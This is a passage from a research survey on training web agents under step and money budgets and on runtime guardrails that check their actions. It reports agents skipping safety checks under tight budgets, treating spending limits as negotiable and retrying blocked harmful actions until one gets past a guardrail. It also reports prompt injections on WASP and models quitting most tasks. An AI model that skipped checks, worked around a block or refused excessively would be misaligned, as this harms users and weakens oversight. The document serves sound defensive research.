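| Charge for every step from the start | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.40 | −0.75 | 3.75 |
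| Subtract a penalty that rises along a smooth curve | 1 | 0.54 | 0 | −0.46 | 3.82 |
| Subtract a penalty proportional to the overspend | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.25 | 14.01 |
| Subtract a learned price | 1 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.30 | 7.46 |
| Subtract both the learned price and the proportional penalty | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.55 | 2.92 |

The last column shows how many percentage points each agent fell short of the one that solved the most tasks within a given budget, averaged over all budgets and experiments. The learned price is a Lagrange multiplier. Each budget has its own multiplier, which rises while more than 5% of attempts go over budget.

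The flat penalty and the proportional penalty each did poorly alone, but combining them worked best. Suppose four attempts with a 10-step budget all fail, after 12, 14, 18 and 20 steps. A flat penalty of 0.3 lowers every reward equally, so the attempts still tie and the agent learns nothing from them. The proportional penalty subtracts 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. Measured against the group's mean, the attempts then score +0.2, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, which favours the shorter ones. The flat penalty helps because it keeps rising if the agent exceeds a particular budget too often, whereas the proportional penalty doesn't depend on how often that happens.

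Giving no reward when the agent exceeds its budget came within half a point of the combination and has no penalty to tune. That difference is too small to show which is better. Most comparisons rest on one training run, and repeating the training with the proportional penalty changed success by about ten points at some budgets.

A fixed reward of −1 generally produced the best compliance, with the agent most often finishing within budget without being cut off. But this reward also ranks a failure within budget above a success just over it, which Lamb and colleagues suggest makes the agent hesitant near the limit. A household agent that stops early and tells the user does little harm, but one that gives up halfway through a payment may leave the user unsure whether she has paid.

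During training, letting attempts run over budget and then giving them no reward worked better than stopping them at the limit. If the limit is 20 steps and an attempt is stopped there, training gets no information about what the agent would have done next. If the attempt instead continues to step 30 and another in its group finishes in time, the late one scores below the group's average, and training makes all its actions less likely, including those after step 20. Giving late successes some reward also lets the agent learn from them how to do the task, which helps most when few attempts finish in time. The extra steps slow training down.

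The trained agents saved steps partly by combining app calls. With a budget of 10 steps, three of the agents made about 1.9 calls per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32 steps. The agent trained only on success made about one call per step with either budget. On a website, an agent that combines actions might click several buttons before looking at the page again, and so miss a pop-up or an item the shop had added to the basket.

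The gains carried over to unfamiliar apps and to a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. However, none of the agents read web pages or managed money or waiting time. No reward produced perfect compliance, so Lamb and colleagues say a strict budget still needs an outside cutoff.

### Planning paid calls at run time

Liu and colleagues argue against training an agent to stay within a money budget when it buys from a changing market. Prices change, services get worse and new tools appear, so what the agent learned goes out of date, and retraining a large model is expensive. Their system, INTENT, leaves the agent's model unchanged and checks its paid calls before they go through.

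When the agent proposes a call, INTENT simulates the rest of the episode as if every call gave the agent what it wanted. This reveals the agent's current plan. A prediction model then estimates the probability $\rho_k$ that planned call $k$ will succeed. An agent that retries until it succeeds needs $1/\rho_k$ attempts on average, so a call with price $c_k$ has an expected cost of $c_k/\rho_k$. With $B_t$ for the money left, INTENT allows the next call only if the agent can afford it and

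$$\gamma \sum_k \frac{c_k}{\rho_k} \le B_t.$$

A larger $\gamma$ makes the system more cautious. If the plan fails the test, INTENT blocks the call and shows the agent the projected plan so it can look for a cheaper one.

Suppose the household agent has 50 cents for paid lookups. It plans a 12-cent price comparison with a 60% chance of success and a 20-cent delivery quote with an 80% chance. The expected cost is $12/0.6 + 20/0.8 = 45$ cents, so with $\gamma = 1$ INTENT allows the plan. If the price comparison has only a 40% chance of success, the expected cost rises to 55 cents and INTENT blocks the plan, although the listed prices still add up to 32 cents.

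Liu and colleagues tested INTENT on 765 tool-use tasks with invented prices. The results below are for GPT-4.1 mini.

| Method | Tasks passed | Tasks within budget | Tokens, relative to the plain agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, no prices shown | 19.1% | 34.5% | 1.00 |
| Prices and spending shown in the prompt | 30.9% | 67.2% | 0.56 |
| Enforced quota of calls for each tool | 46.4% | 100% | 0.84 |
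| INTENT | 63.8% | 100% | 1.70 |

INTENT passed twice as many tasks as prompting did, but part of that improvement came from enforcement, since simple quotas alone reached 46.4%. Planning added 17 points and used about twice as many tokens as the quotas, but those tokens did not count against the budget, which in these tests covered only the paid tools. INTENT makes sense when a single call is expensive. It suits the household agent less well, because most of the pages that agent opens are free and its main expense is tokens.

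Training an agent to stay within a budget takes a lot of resources upfront, while planning takes extra resources in every episode. Neither study compared the two approaches on the same tasks, so it is unclear how many episodes it takes for training to use fewer resources overall.

### One agent with two levels of effort

Ye and colleagues let the user choose how sparingly the agent should call tools. They first examined 221 attempts by Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools. An AI judge found at least one unnecessary tool call in 83% of the attempts, and 68% of all calls were removable.

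Their method, CARE-PO, gives each training task a reference budget, which a model estimates beforehand from a successful attempt. With $u$ for the calls used as a share of that budget, a correct answer earns

$$R = 1 + 0.5\tanh\big(\gamma(1-u)\big).$$

The function $\tanh$ rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the reward stays between 0.5 and 1.5. Repeated calls count twice in $u$, which also rises when the agent fails to find the necessary evidence. The value of $\gamma$ is 1.5 when the prompt contains a "low effort" tag and about 0.67 when it contains a "high effort" tag.

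With a reference budget of five calls, a correct answer with all the evidence earns a reward of 1.27 after three calls at low effort and 0.64 after eight. At high effort, the same answers earn 1.13 and 0.81. The five extra calls reduce the reward about twice as much at low effort as at high effort.

| Model size | Untrained: success, calls | Low effort: success, calls | High effort: success, calls |
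|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5%, 8.27 | 31.9%, 5.01 | 31.9%, 7.60 |
| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.26 | 39.8%, 3.42 | 43.8%, 4.44 |
| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.66 | 57.4%, 5.20 | 54.7%, 6.12 |

On GAIA, the trained agents made fewer calls with little or no loss of success, though the "high" setting did not always have the higher success rate. For the 9-billion-parameter model at low effort, more than half of the saving came from attempts that would otherwise have reached the 20-call cap, nearly all of which had failed. Stating a call budget in the prompt without training reduced that model's success rate to 35.4% and slightly increased the number of calls it made.

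Rewarding efficiency can also lead an agent to make almost no calls. One competing method compares each attempt with the shortest correct attempt in its group, so the standard tightens as the agent improves. With the largest model, this method produced an agent that made 0.01 calls per attempt. CARE-PO avoided this problem at all three model sizes, perhaps because its reference budgets are fixed, it penalizes missing evidence, and it adds a known successful attempt to each training group.

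Even so, the AI judge classed as necessary 21% of the calls that the 9-billion-parameter agent saved at low effort. The agent also became less accurate on four sets of simpler questions at both effort levels.

### How a tight budget removes checks

Ye and colleagues count verifying an already confirmed result as waste. That is sensible for a factual question whose answer won't change during the search. But in a live online shop, a second look at the basket may reveal a delivery fee or an added item.

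Suppose the household agent needs three steps to read the subscription terms, and skipping them leads to an unwanted subscription in 2% of episodes. The agent gets a reward of 1 for an order finished within budget, nothing for a late one, and a penalty for each unwanted subscription. The invented completion rates below show how the budget changes the penalty needed to make reading the terms worthwhile.

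| Budget | Finished in time without the check | Finished in time with the check | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 steps | 98% | 97% | More than 0.5 |
| 20 steps | 90% | 75% | More than 7.5 |

With a penalty of 2, the agent would learn to check under the generous budget and skip the check under the tight one. An adjusting multiplier could eventually rise above 7.5, but the agent would then finish only three quarters of its orders in time.

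In the SafeTask experiments, most requests asked for as few tool calls as possible, and ordinary training taught the agents to skip checks. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) lists step budgets and time limits among the conditions that force an agent to choose between failing a task and skipping a safety check. In its first experiment, trip-planning agents kept fewer of the rules when episodes ran beyond 50 steps or when tools returned errors. Adherence fell more for explicit requirements, such as the user's travel budget, than for commonsense ones. The experiment varied episode length and tool reliability but did not tighten the step budget, so it is only indirect evidence that tight budgets lead agents to skip safety checks.

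Lamb and colleagues' prompts contain the same conflict. The general instructions tell the agent to make sure everything works before any irreversible change, while the call-budget instructions tell it not to make a call "just in case". AppWorld's scoring also checks for unintended changes, so an agent that made one would normally fail the task. But the reported results cover success and spending, so they would not show whether the agent skipped a check without consequences.

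Efficiency may also transfer to new websites better than caution does. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained small models on examples that were both efficient and careful, using a simulated office with a calendar, email and tasks. Training raised one model's success in an unfamiliar simulated shop from 74% to 83%. The efficient habits carried over, but the habit of asking before destructive actions carried over only partly, because the models had tied it to the names of the office tools. Adding labels that described each tool's effects helped only a little. An agent trained to save steps on practice sites may therefore reach an unfamiliar shop's checkout quickly but pay without asking.

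### Checks to leave out of the budget

A designer can reduce this conflict by not counting the most important checks against the agent's budget. A useful starting point is Kovalenko and Redchych's definition, which calls a run safe if the user confirmed every destructive action, the agent read the relevant information before changing it, and the agent never repeated an action that would take effect twice. These rules suggest the following division for the household order.

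| Step | Counts against the budget? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the final total and any recurring charges before paying | No | A late fee or subscription may first appear here |
| Ask before a subscription or an irreversible action | No, and neither does the wait for an answer | A slow reply shouldn't discourage the agent from asking |
| Look for the order after the payment page freezes | No | Pressing the button again could buy everything twice |
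| Compare a sixth detergent | Yes | A slightly worse choice does little harm |
| Reread a page that cannot have changed | Yes | The agent learns nothing new |

Experiments directly support checking whether a payment went through after the page freezes. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) simulated errors that left it unclear whether an action had succeeded. On two business tasks, an agent that retried without checking duplicated the action in 20% to 76% of runs, depending on the task and how severe the faults were. An agent that checked first duplicated it in 0% to 20% of runs. The check accounted for most of the improvement.

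The exemption needs a ceiling, or the agent could do its ordinary browsing under the name of checking. If an episode takes $n$ steps, $e$ of them exempt, and the ceiling is $m$, the charged number is

$$n - \min(e, m).$$

With a ceiling of four, an episode of 23 steps that includes three exempt ones counts as 20. In the earlier example, the careful agent would then finish as many orders within budget as the hasty one, and any positive penalty for harm would make checking the better choice. Questions to the user need a separate, small allowance so that the agent doesn't ask constantly. Neither Lamb and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues exempted any checks, so how well this works in training is still unknown.

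### Money budgets when models get cheaper

The provider still pays for exempt checks, but each one costs less as models get cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. A score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score, and the rate slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later.

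In the ClawBench trials, GLM-5 cost $0.64 per task. If the cost of the same performance fell at the average rate, it would be about $0.34 after three months and $0.05 after a year. A $0.64 budget would then pay for 13 times as much work, so it would hardly restrain an agent that kept retrying the same click.

A fixed token budget has the opposite problem, because it stays just as tight when tokens become cheaper. Suppose reading the subscription terms uses two cents' worth of tokens, and skipping them carries a 2% risk of at least one unwanted delivery at $56.55. The expected loss from skipping them is $1.13, more than 50 times the cost of reading them. After a 13-fold fall in token prices, the expected loss would be more than 700 times the cost, but an agent with the same token budget would have just as much reason to skip them.

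The 13-fold figure comes from tests of mathematics, science and games, so it is only a rough guide to web tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of the annual decline that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the measure and the level of performance. A provider that moves to a stronger model may see its bill rise. Cheaper tokens don't make the user's time less valuable or lower the price of an outside data service. It is therefore better to set separate budgets for tokens, paid calls and waiting time, and to review the token budget every few months.

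An agent that reads its budget from the prompt can accept a new figure without retraining, but it may not use a much larger budget well. Lamb and colleagues trained their larger model on 10 to 29 steps and tested it on 4 to 36, but they tested token budgets only within the training range. Liu and colleagues changed tool prices by at most 50%. A year of price declines at the average rate would go far beyond either test, so a provider should first test the revised budget on a practice site and count the checks the agent skips as well as the orders it completes.

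## Checking the constrained-learning proposals made for web agents

Most of the experiments on constrained training described so far used robots, chat models or simulated tools. Three preprints from February and March 2026 apply it to agents that operate websites, combining budgets with protection against rare, severe losses. They offer little evidence, since one has a results table with serious problems and the other two describe their results only in words. Their ideas are still sensible, and other research supports the best one, that an agent should sometimes stop.

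### Limits on requests, delay and failure

The earliest of the three, *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk*, by Ma, Yue and colleagues, combines separate Lagrange multipliers for requests, delay and failures with a CVaR term for the worst failures. This combination suits the web because one failure there can lead to others. If a shop rejects the household agent's payment form, for example, the agent may resubmit it several times, trigger the shop's bot detection and lose the basket.

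*Dual-Constrained Agentic PPO for Web Agents* (Dubois, Moreau and Lefèvre, 2026) proposes a similar method called DCAPPO. Its costs are calls to outside services, delay and money. Mistaken payments, account deletions and wrong submissions carry fixed penalties, which the CVaR term covers. The paper's best argument is for giving each cost its own multiplier. Suppose an agent makes 15 calls against a limit of 12 and takes 45 seconds against a limit of 60. It is 25% over one limit and 25% under the other, so a shared multiplier that responds to the sum of these percentages would not rise, but a separate multiplier on calls would.

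To keep training stable, DCAPPO also scales down the training signal from steps associated with severe failures. This may counteract CVaR, which makes the agent learn more from its worst episodes. Measurements are needed to determine which effect is larger.

### When stopping is the right outcome

Bianchi, Rossi and Conti (2026) begin *Feasibility-Aware Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Web Tasks* by observing that some web tasks have no permitted solution. A site may require a login the agent doesn't have, or block the agent after too many requests. If the household user rules out both subscriptions and smaller packs, the agent can't meet her $60 limit, because the usual packs cost $61.95 with delivery. It should stop and tell her why, but it earns nothing for doing so if the reward is for completed orders.

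*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) applies the same idea to single instructions. For example, if a user asks the agent to click the red button and every button is blue, ending the task counts as the correct action and clicking a blue button counts as an error.

Bianchi and colleagues add a feasibility estimator, a model that predicts the probability $\hat p_t$ that at least one permitted sequence of actions still leads to the goal. With $B_t$ for the remaining steps and $\tau$ for a threshold, the agent stops when

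$$\hat p_t < \tau \quad \text{or} \quad B_t \le 0.$$

They choose the threshold by trying several values on practice tasks, but a small calculation shows what it should depend on. Suppose a finished order is worth $5 to the user and continuing costs 50 cents. If the agent can't finish, there is a 10% chance that it does $20 worth of harm while trying. Continuing is worthwhile only if

$$5p - 0.50 - (1-p)(0.1 \times 20) > 0,$$

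which means that $p$ must exceed 0.36. If failed attempts never did harm, 0.10 would be enough. In this example, the possible harm matters more than the wasted steps.

Constrained training could in principle teach an agent to stop without an estimator, since stopping early does no harm and uses few resources. An estimator has the advantage of producing a probability, which a designer can compare with actual outcomes.

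The training labels make that comparison less reliable than it sounds. Bianchi and colleagues label a situation feasible if they have seen a permitted route to the goal in a limited set of trial attempts or an earlier success. But failing to find a route doesn't prove that none exists. If each attempt has a 20% chance of finding an existing route, five independent attempts will all miss it with probability $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. An estimator trained on such labels learns which tasks the current agent tends to fail, and it may cause the agent to give up on tasks that a better agent could finish. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can be imperfect and that poor estimates can end difficult tasks too early.

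Checking at every step also risks stopping episodes that would have succeeded. If each check has an independent 1% chance of stopping such an episode, 20 checks will stop about 18% of them. The paper describes no correction for this.

### Ma and colleagues' results table

Of the three papers, only the one by Ma and colleagues prints numerical results. Each row adds to the constraints in the row above.

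| Training | Requests per task | Page delay (ms) | Failure penalty factor | Tasks completed | Cost per success | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 10–12 | 500–600 | 1.0–1.5 | 72.3% | 0.45 | 18.2% |
| Budget limits | 8–10 | 600–700 | 1.2–2.0 | 74.8% | 0.43 | 16.1% |
| Budget and failure limits | 7–9 | 500–650 | 1.5–2.5 | 77.1% | 0.38 | 14.4% |
| CVaR added | 6–8 | 550–650 | 2.0–3.5 | 80.5% | 0.32 | 12.5% |

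Taken at face value, the full method completes 8.2 percentage points more tasks than unconstrained training, at a 29% lower cost per success. Failures fall by

$$\frac{18.2 - 12.5}{18.2} \approx 31\%.$$

The abstract puts this reduction at 18% to 26%. Abstracts rarely understate results, so the difference suggests that these figures come from a comparison the paper doesn't print. The abstract also reports savings "at equivalent completion rates", but the completion rates in the table are not equivalent. In every row, completed and failed tasks add up to less than 100%, leaving 7.0% to 9.5% of tasks with no stated outcome.

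The rows differ in the failure penalty factor as well as the training method. The factor is 1.0 to 1.5 without constraints and 2.0 to 3.5 with the full method. If it is a setting, the larger penalty alone could have made the agent more careful, and the table doesn't separate its effect from that of CVaR. If it is a measured result, the full method's failures drew the largest penalties.

The method and experiment sections also give different limits. The method section sets them at 12 requests, a 600-millisecond average delay and a failure cost of 3.0. The experiment section keeps the delay limit but allows 35 requests and a failure cost of 7.0. The unconstrained agent sends 10 to 12 requests, which satisfies either request limit, so a multiplier on requests would not have risen. The request limit therefore doesn't explain why the constrained agents send fewer. The unconstrained agent is also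 the only one whose whole delay range stays within 600 milliseconds. Adding budget limits apparently made the agent reach or exceed a delay limit it had been meeting.

There is also a conflict between the formulas. The first subtracts the cost penalties from the reward, as a Lagrangian should. The later joint objective adds them, along with the CVaR term:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] + \sum_i \lambda_i\left(\mathbb{E}[C_i] - b_i\right) + \mu\,\text{CVaR}_\beta(Z).$$

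Here $b_i$ is the limit on cost $i$, $Z$ is the loss from failures and $\mu$ sets the weight on the worst losses. If training maximises this expression, an agent with a multiplier of 0.1 gains 0.3 points by going three requests over its limit, and if training minimises it, the agent learns to fail its tasks. The sign of the penalties may be a printing error, because another formula in the paper subtracts them. But that formula uses control coefficients from stated ranges, such as 0.1 to 1.5 for cost, so it is unclear whether the experiment used self-adjusting multipliers or weights set by hand. Readers could check this in the code, but the paper doesn't link to any.

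The results are also of doubtful use to a designer whose agent is a language model. Ma and colleagues describe a policy network whose input is 224 numbers representing page features, past actions and tool waiting times. None of these numbers represents the user's request, so the network could not distinguish "compare prices" from "place the order" if its inputs were the same for both tasks.

### Results described only in words

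Dubois and colleagues describe a better experiment. It has 1,560 tasks from 62 website templates, with no template shared between training and testing. They compare DCAPPO with ordinary PPO, with cost limits alone and with CVaR alone, and run each method five times. They report that DCAPPO completed more tasks, incurred lower costs and had fewer severe failures, but they give no figures for any of these results, although they had said in the methods section that they would report averages and standard deviations.

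The abstract makes it harder to tell what was done, because it reads "we recommend evaluation" on 1,200 to 1,800 tasks and presents a reduction in severe failures as the method's target. The paper's two illustrations show example web tasks and a diagram of a safety method, but no measurements from the experiment. Measurements are especially important here because the test set has only 180 tasks. The worst 10% of a run is 18 episodes, so a few unlucky payments could change which method looks safest.

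Bianchi and colleagues also chose their comparison well. They describe 400 test tasks, each attempted up to five times, and one of the competing methods stops when few steps remain. A feasibility estimator is worth building only if it beats that rule. They write that theirs did, with fewer wasted steps and fewer violations, and that they report 95% confidence intervals. But the paper includes neither the intervals nor the results they would belong to, and both of its illustrations are examples from outside the experiment.

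Their selection of tasks may also have favoured easy decisions. The introduction lists unstable page layouts as one reason a task can become infeasible, but the researchers removed pages that did not load consistently in three trials.

The references are another reason for doubt. The two papers share 13 references, and all but the one by Ma and colleagues have titles on other subjects, such as money laundering, credit-card customers and trade forecasting. Both papers cite the same article on digital human-resources systems to support statements about constrained reinforcement learning, so readers can't check those statements from the source given.

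None of the three papers links to code, data or a list of tasks. The two later papers cite the first but don't repeat its experiment.

### Better evidence on stopping

Other studies report tests of parts of Bianchi and colleagues' idea. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed tools that every successful attempt had used, to make 1,036 tasks impossible. Reviewers checked 283 of these tasks and agreed that 268 were impossible. Although instructed to judge feasibility first, nine models wrongly continued on 23.5% to 73.9% of tasks. GPT-5.5, which did best, used about 1,300 tokens when it stopped and 6,000 when it carried on and failed.

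Having one model plan the task and another carry it out reduced wrong continuations to as little as 2.6%. A planner that stopped on every task would score even better, so this measure should be read alongside a count of the feasible tasks abandoned. The paper's counts also seem inconsistent. For all nine models, the number of impossible tasks recorded as completed correctly equals the number wrongly continued, yet the paper also reports how many tokens such runs used before failing. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models sometimes remembered answers from public tests.

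Three further studies measured what stopping saves and loses. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked five leading models after each step whether they could still finish. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three small models. One of their two test environments was WebShop, a simulated shop in which the agent searches for and buys a requested item. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, trained a small separate model to recognise coding runs that were likely to fail.

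| Study and setting | Saving from stopping | Successful work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, four kinds of task | 28% to 64% of tokens in failed runs | 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points of success |
| Ruan and colleagues, WebShop | 25% to 55% of all tokens | About 10% of successes, the chosen target |
| Liang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified | 4.5% of the cost per success | 3 of 306 successes |
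| Liang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Pro | 24.2% of the cost per success | 40 of 144 successes |

Cost per success, the measure that Ma and colleagues emphasise, can mislead. In the last row, it fell by almost a quarter although the monitor stopped 40 runs that would have solved their tasks. A percentage saving can also reflect very few runs. The 4.5% saving in the row above came from stopping just nine of 425 runs, six that would have failed and three that would have succeeded.

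Accurately predicting failure isn't enough to make stopping save money, either. Claude Opus 5 predicted failure best in that study, but using it as a monitor raised the cost per success by 34.7% because its checks were expensive.

Ruan and colleagues also deal with the accumulation of errors over repeated checks. They set a target for the share of successful episodes that must survive all the checks together, then search for the best way to divide the permitted losses among the first six rounds. To guarantee such a target with 95% confidence, a designer needs enough successful test episodes. Even if the rule stops none of $n$ successes, the highest survival rate the test can guarantee is

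$$0.05^{1/n}.$$

A guarantee of 99% therefore takes about 299 successful episodes. To produce that many different successes on a test set of 400 tasks, like the one Bianchi and colleagues describe, an agent would have to solve about three quarters of the tasks.

A predictor may also detect hard tasks without detecting which attempts are going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tests for this by comparing successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task. The difference matters for the household agent because it can start again if one attempt has gone wrong, but should go back to the user if the task is impossible.

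A written instruction may achieve much of the safety improvement that the preprints propose to get from training. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks in which a harmless request left out something important. They told the models to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information. Average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Telling the models only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17.

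The averages combine very different results. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score more than doubled, but it quit 72% of the tasks. GPT-5 quit 12%, and its score rose from 1.78 to 2.11, while the smallest Llama model never quit. Another language model assigned the scores. Every scenario was designed to be risky, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the instruction would interrupt an ordinary detergent order. Still, the instruction takes almost no effort to try, and a trained method should have to outperform it.

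### What to ask of the next such claim

These problems suggest five things that a paper on constrained web agents should provide:

- The names of its sites or benchmarks, with a list of tasks. Nobody can repeat an experiment on "30 to 70" unnamed templates.
- Equal conditions for every method, including the same tasks, limits and penalties. At least one limit should be tight enough that the unconstrained agent breaks it.
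- Several training runs, with the spread between them. The differences of about ten percentage points between repeated runs in Lamb and colleagues' budget experiments exceed the entire gain in Ma and colleagues' table.
- Raw counts of each kind of harm and of the opportunities for it. A single failure rate can put a page that timed out in the same category as an unwanted payment.
- An untrained baseline, run both with and without a written instruction to stop when no safe route exists.

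Kang and colleagues, who trained a desktop agent without a multiplier, meet several of these demands by naming their benchmarks and reporting the untrained model's scores, and they also release their training recordings. On web tasks, Ruan and colleagues come closest, naming the environment and the models and repeating the analysis with 20 random seeds. But their classifiers learn to predict task failure rather than harm. If the household agent's training data counted every completed order as a success, a classifier trained this way would learn to allow an order that included an unwanted subscription.

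## Checks on each action while the agent runs

Constrained training makes harmful clicks less likely but rarely eliminates them. Even if the household agent exactly meets its limit of two unwanted subscriptions per 1,000 orders, a user who orders once a week has about a 10% chance of getting at least one unwanted subscription in a year, assuming the agent's mistakes are independent. The risk may be higher on a live shop with unfamiliar pages. A guardrail can stop a harmful click, or send it to the user, before the browser carries it out.

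### One payment and five checks

Suppose the agent has filled the basket and proposes to press "Place order". The provider can surround that click with five checks:

1. A program compares the page's address with a list of permitted sites.
2. Software outside the model, or the payment card itself, compares the total with what remains of the user's $60.
3. A classifier, usually another language model, estimates how risky the click is.
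4. If the risk is high, the user reviews the order and approves or rejects it.
5. After the payment, the program records the order and compares it with the request, so that someone can cancel a mistake early.

| Proposed payment | Site check | Spending cap | Classifier and user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off order, $54.95 | Passes | Passes | The user approves |
| Usual packs, $61.95 | Passes | Blocked | Not reached |
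| Subscription, $56.55 today | Passes | Passes | Stopped only if the user notices the monthly charge |
| $49 order on an imitation of the shop | Blocked | Not reached | Not reached |

The site check has to cover every page the agent opens, because the agent can leak private data through a web address before it reaches the checkout. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns about this kind of leak. The check does not protect against a dishonest seller or a planted review on a permitted site.

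The SEAM trials found that agents often treat a stated budget as negotiable, so the spending cap should be enforced outside the model. This cap also limits the damage if a payment page freezes and the agent presses the button again. With a $60 cap, one order for $54.95 leaves $5.05, so a second identical order fails.

The record should hold the request, the final page, the total and the user's approval. It can serve as evidence in a dispute, but its more immediate use is to help the user recover from a mistake. If the program finds a monthly charge in the order confirmation, for example, the user can cancel before the next delivery.

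### Recognising a risky click

The classifier has the hardest job of the five, and the largest test of it on real websites comes from Zheng, Liao and colleagues, in *WebGuard*. Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each of 193 sites looking for actions that change something. They carried out an action only when they could not otherwise tell what it would do, and reviewers then checked the labels. The resulting 4,939 actions have three risk levels:

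- SAFE actions have trivial effects that the user can undo at once, such as typing a review without submitting it.
- LOW actions have minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding an item to a basket.
- HIGH actions have significant or irreversible effects, or may affect other people, such as posting the review or deleting an account.

Without special training, the strongest general-purpose models labelled only about 60% of the actions correctly. OpenAI's o3 recognised between 26% and 51% of the high-risk actions, depending on the test set and input format. Zheng and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model, which reads screenshots, on 1,982 of the labelled actions.

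| Test set | Accuracy, before → after | High-risk actions recognised, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| New actions, mostly on familiar sites | 39.0% → 86.7% | 20.2% → 83.2% |
| New sites of familiar kinds | 42.8% → 87.8% | 21.1% → 90.2% |
| Rarely visited sites | 26.6% → 84.6% | 14.0% → 86.0% |
| Social and entertainment sites, absent from training | 38.3% → 75.2% | 22.3% → 66.8% |
| All test actions | 37% → 80% | 20% → 76% |

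That is a large gain for a 7-billion-parameter model, but the model still misses about a quarter of high-risk actions overall and a third on unfamiliar kinds of sites. Zheng and colleagues consider even a 95% detection rate too low for actions such as payments, because one risky action in 20 would get past the guardrail.

The models also flagged actions too early. They tended to label a "Checkout" button HIGH, although pressing it often only opens the next page, and they made the same mistake with intermediate steps of a passport application. In the household order, such a guardrail might interrupt the user at both "Checkout" and "Place order".

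WebGuard's classifier receives the page, the proposed action and the definitions of the levels, but not the user's request. It can therefore detect that "Place order" commits money, but not whether the user wanted the order. The tested models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well score higher.

### From single actions to whole tasks

*HarmonyGuard* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) checks an agent's reasoning instead of its clicks. One model turns security documents into a database of rules. Another compares each step of the agent's reasoning with the previous step and judges whether the agent is breaking a rule and whether it has drifted from the task. If it finds either problem, the agent receives an explanation and reconsiders. Confirmed violations are added to the database as examples for later checks.

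The method reached more than 90% compliance with the rules in every category, but the agents without a guardrail scored nearly as high on one of the two benchmarks.

| Test | Rules kept, without → with HarmonyGuard | Task completed within the rules, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| ST-WebAgentBench, consent | 88.7% → 92.5% | 3.4% → 4.7% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, boundaries | 95.6% → 99.4% | 6.3% → 7.7% |
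| ST-WebAgentBench, execution | 87.6% → 91.5% | 6.8% → 8.1% |
| WASP, four kinds of prompt injection | 38.1–66.7% → 90.5–100% | 28.6–66.6% → 66.7–90.5% |

The high compliance on ST-WebAgentBench is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that completes fewer than one task in ten has few chances to break a rule. The WASP results are much stronger evidence, since the agents there also finished more tasks. Putting the security document in the agent's prompt was enough to stop most plain-text injections. It helped much less against planted links, where HarmonyGuard made the bigger difference.

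Chen and colleagues also tried giving the checking model the agent's whole history. The model then tended to attribute earlier violations to the current step, and the agent completed 4.2% of the 235 tasks within the rules, compared with 5.2% without checks and 6.0% with the two-step comparison. These are about 10, 12 and 14 tasks, so chance could explain the differences.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) is the clearest test of whether good judgements about single actions make whole tasks safer, though it covers desktop computers. It tested how well guardrails could classify 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Unlike WebGuard's classifier, these guardrails received the user's instruction. The best one, which used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, classified 79.9% of the actions correctly.

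They then placed that guardrail in front of an agent attempting 45 complete tasks. Each task had a harmless instruction, a safe way to finish and a tempting unsafe shortcut. For example, an agent asked to clear the user's YouTube history could also wipe the rest of the browsing history.

| Outcome | No guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Finished safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Finished unsafely | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
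| Stopped after repeated blocks | – | 2 (4.4%) |

The guardrail made one unsafe run safe and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that had been safe. The experiment used 45 tasks and one guardrail, so it can't establish the exact size of the benefit, but the results don't suggest a large one.

This is partly because the 79.9% includes many easy cases. The Gemini guardrail correctly classified every action from ordinary tasks, but only half of those from tasks with added hazards. The shortcut that misled the agent often misled the guardrail too. Another guardrail, DeAction, scored 84% on its developers' own benchmark but 58% on OSGuard, where it recognised only 21% of the unsafe actions.

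Retries are another weakness. After a block, the agent in OSGuard could revise its proposal twice before the program ended the episode. Suppose a guardrail independently recognises 70% of harmful proposals, which is about what the Gemini guardrail's scores imply for unsafe actions. If the agent keeps proposing harmful variants, the chance that one of three gets through is

$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66.$$

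An agent that gives up or finds the safe route will do better than this. But *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners discussed below, notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a refusal.

### False alarms and tired users

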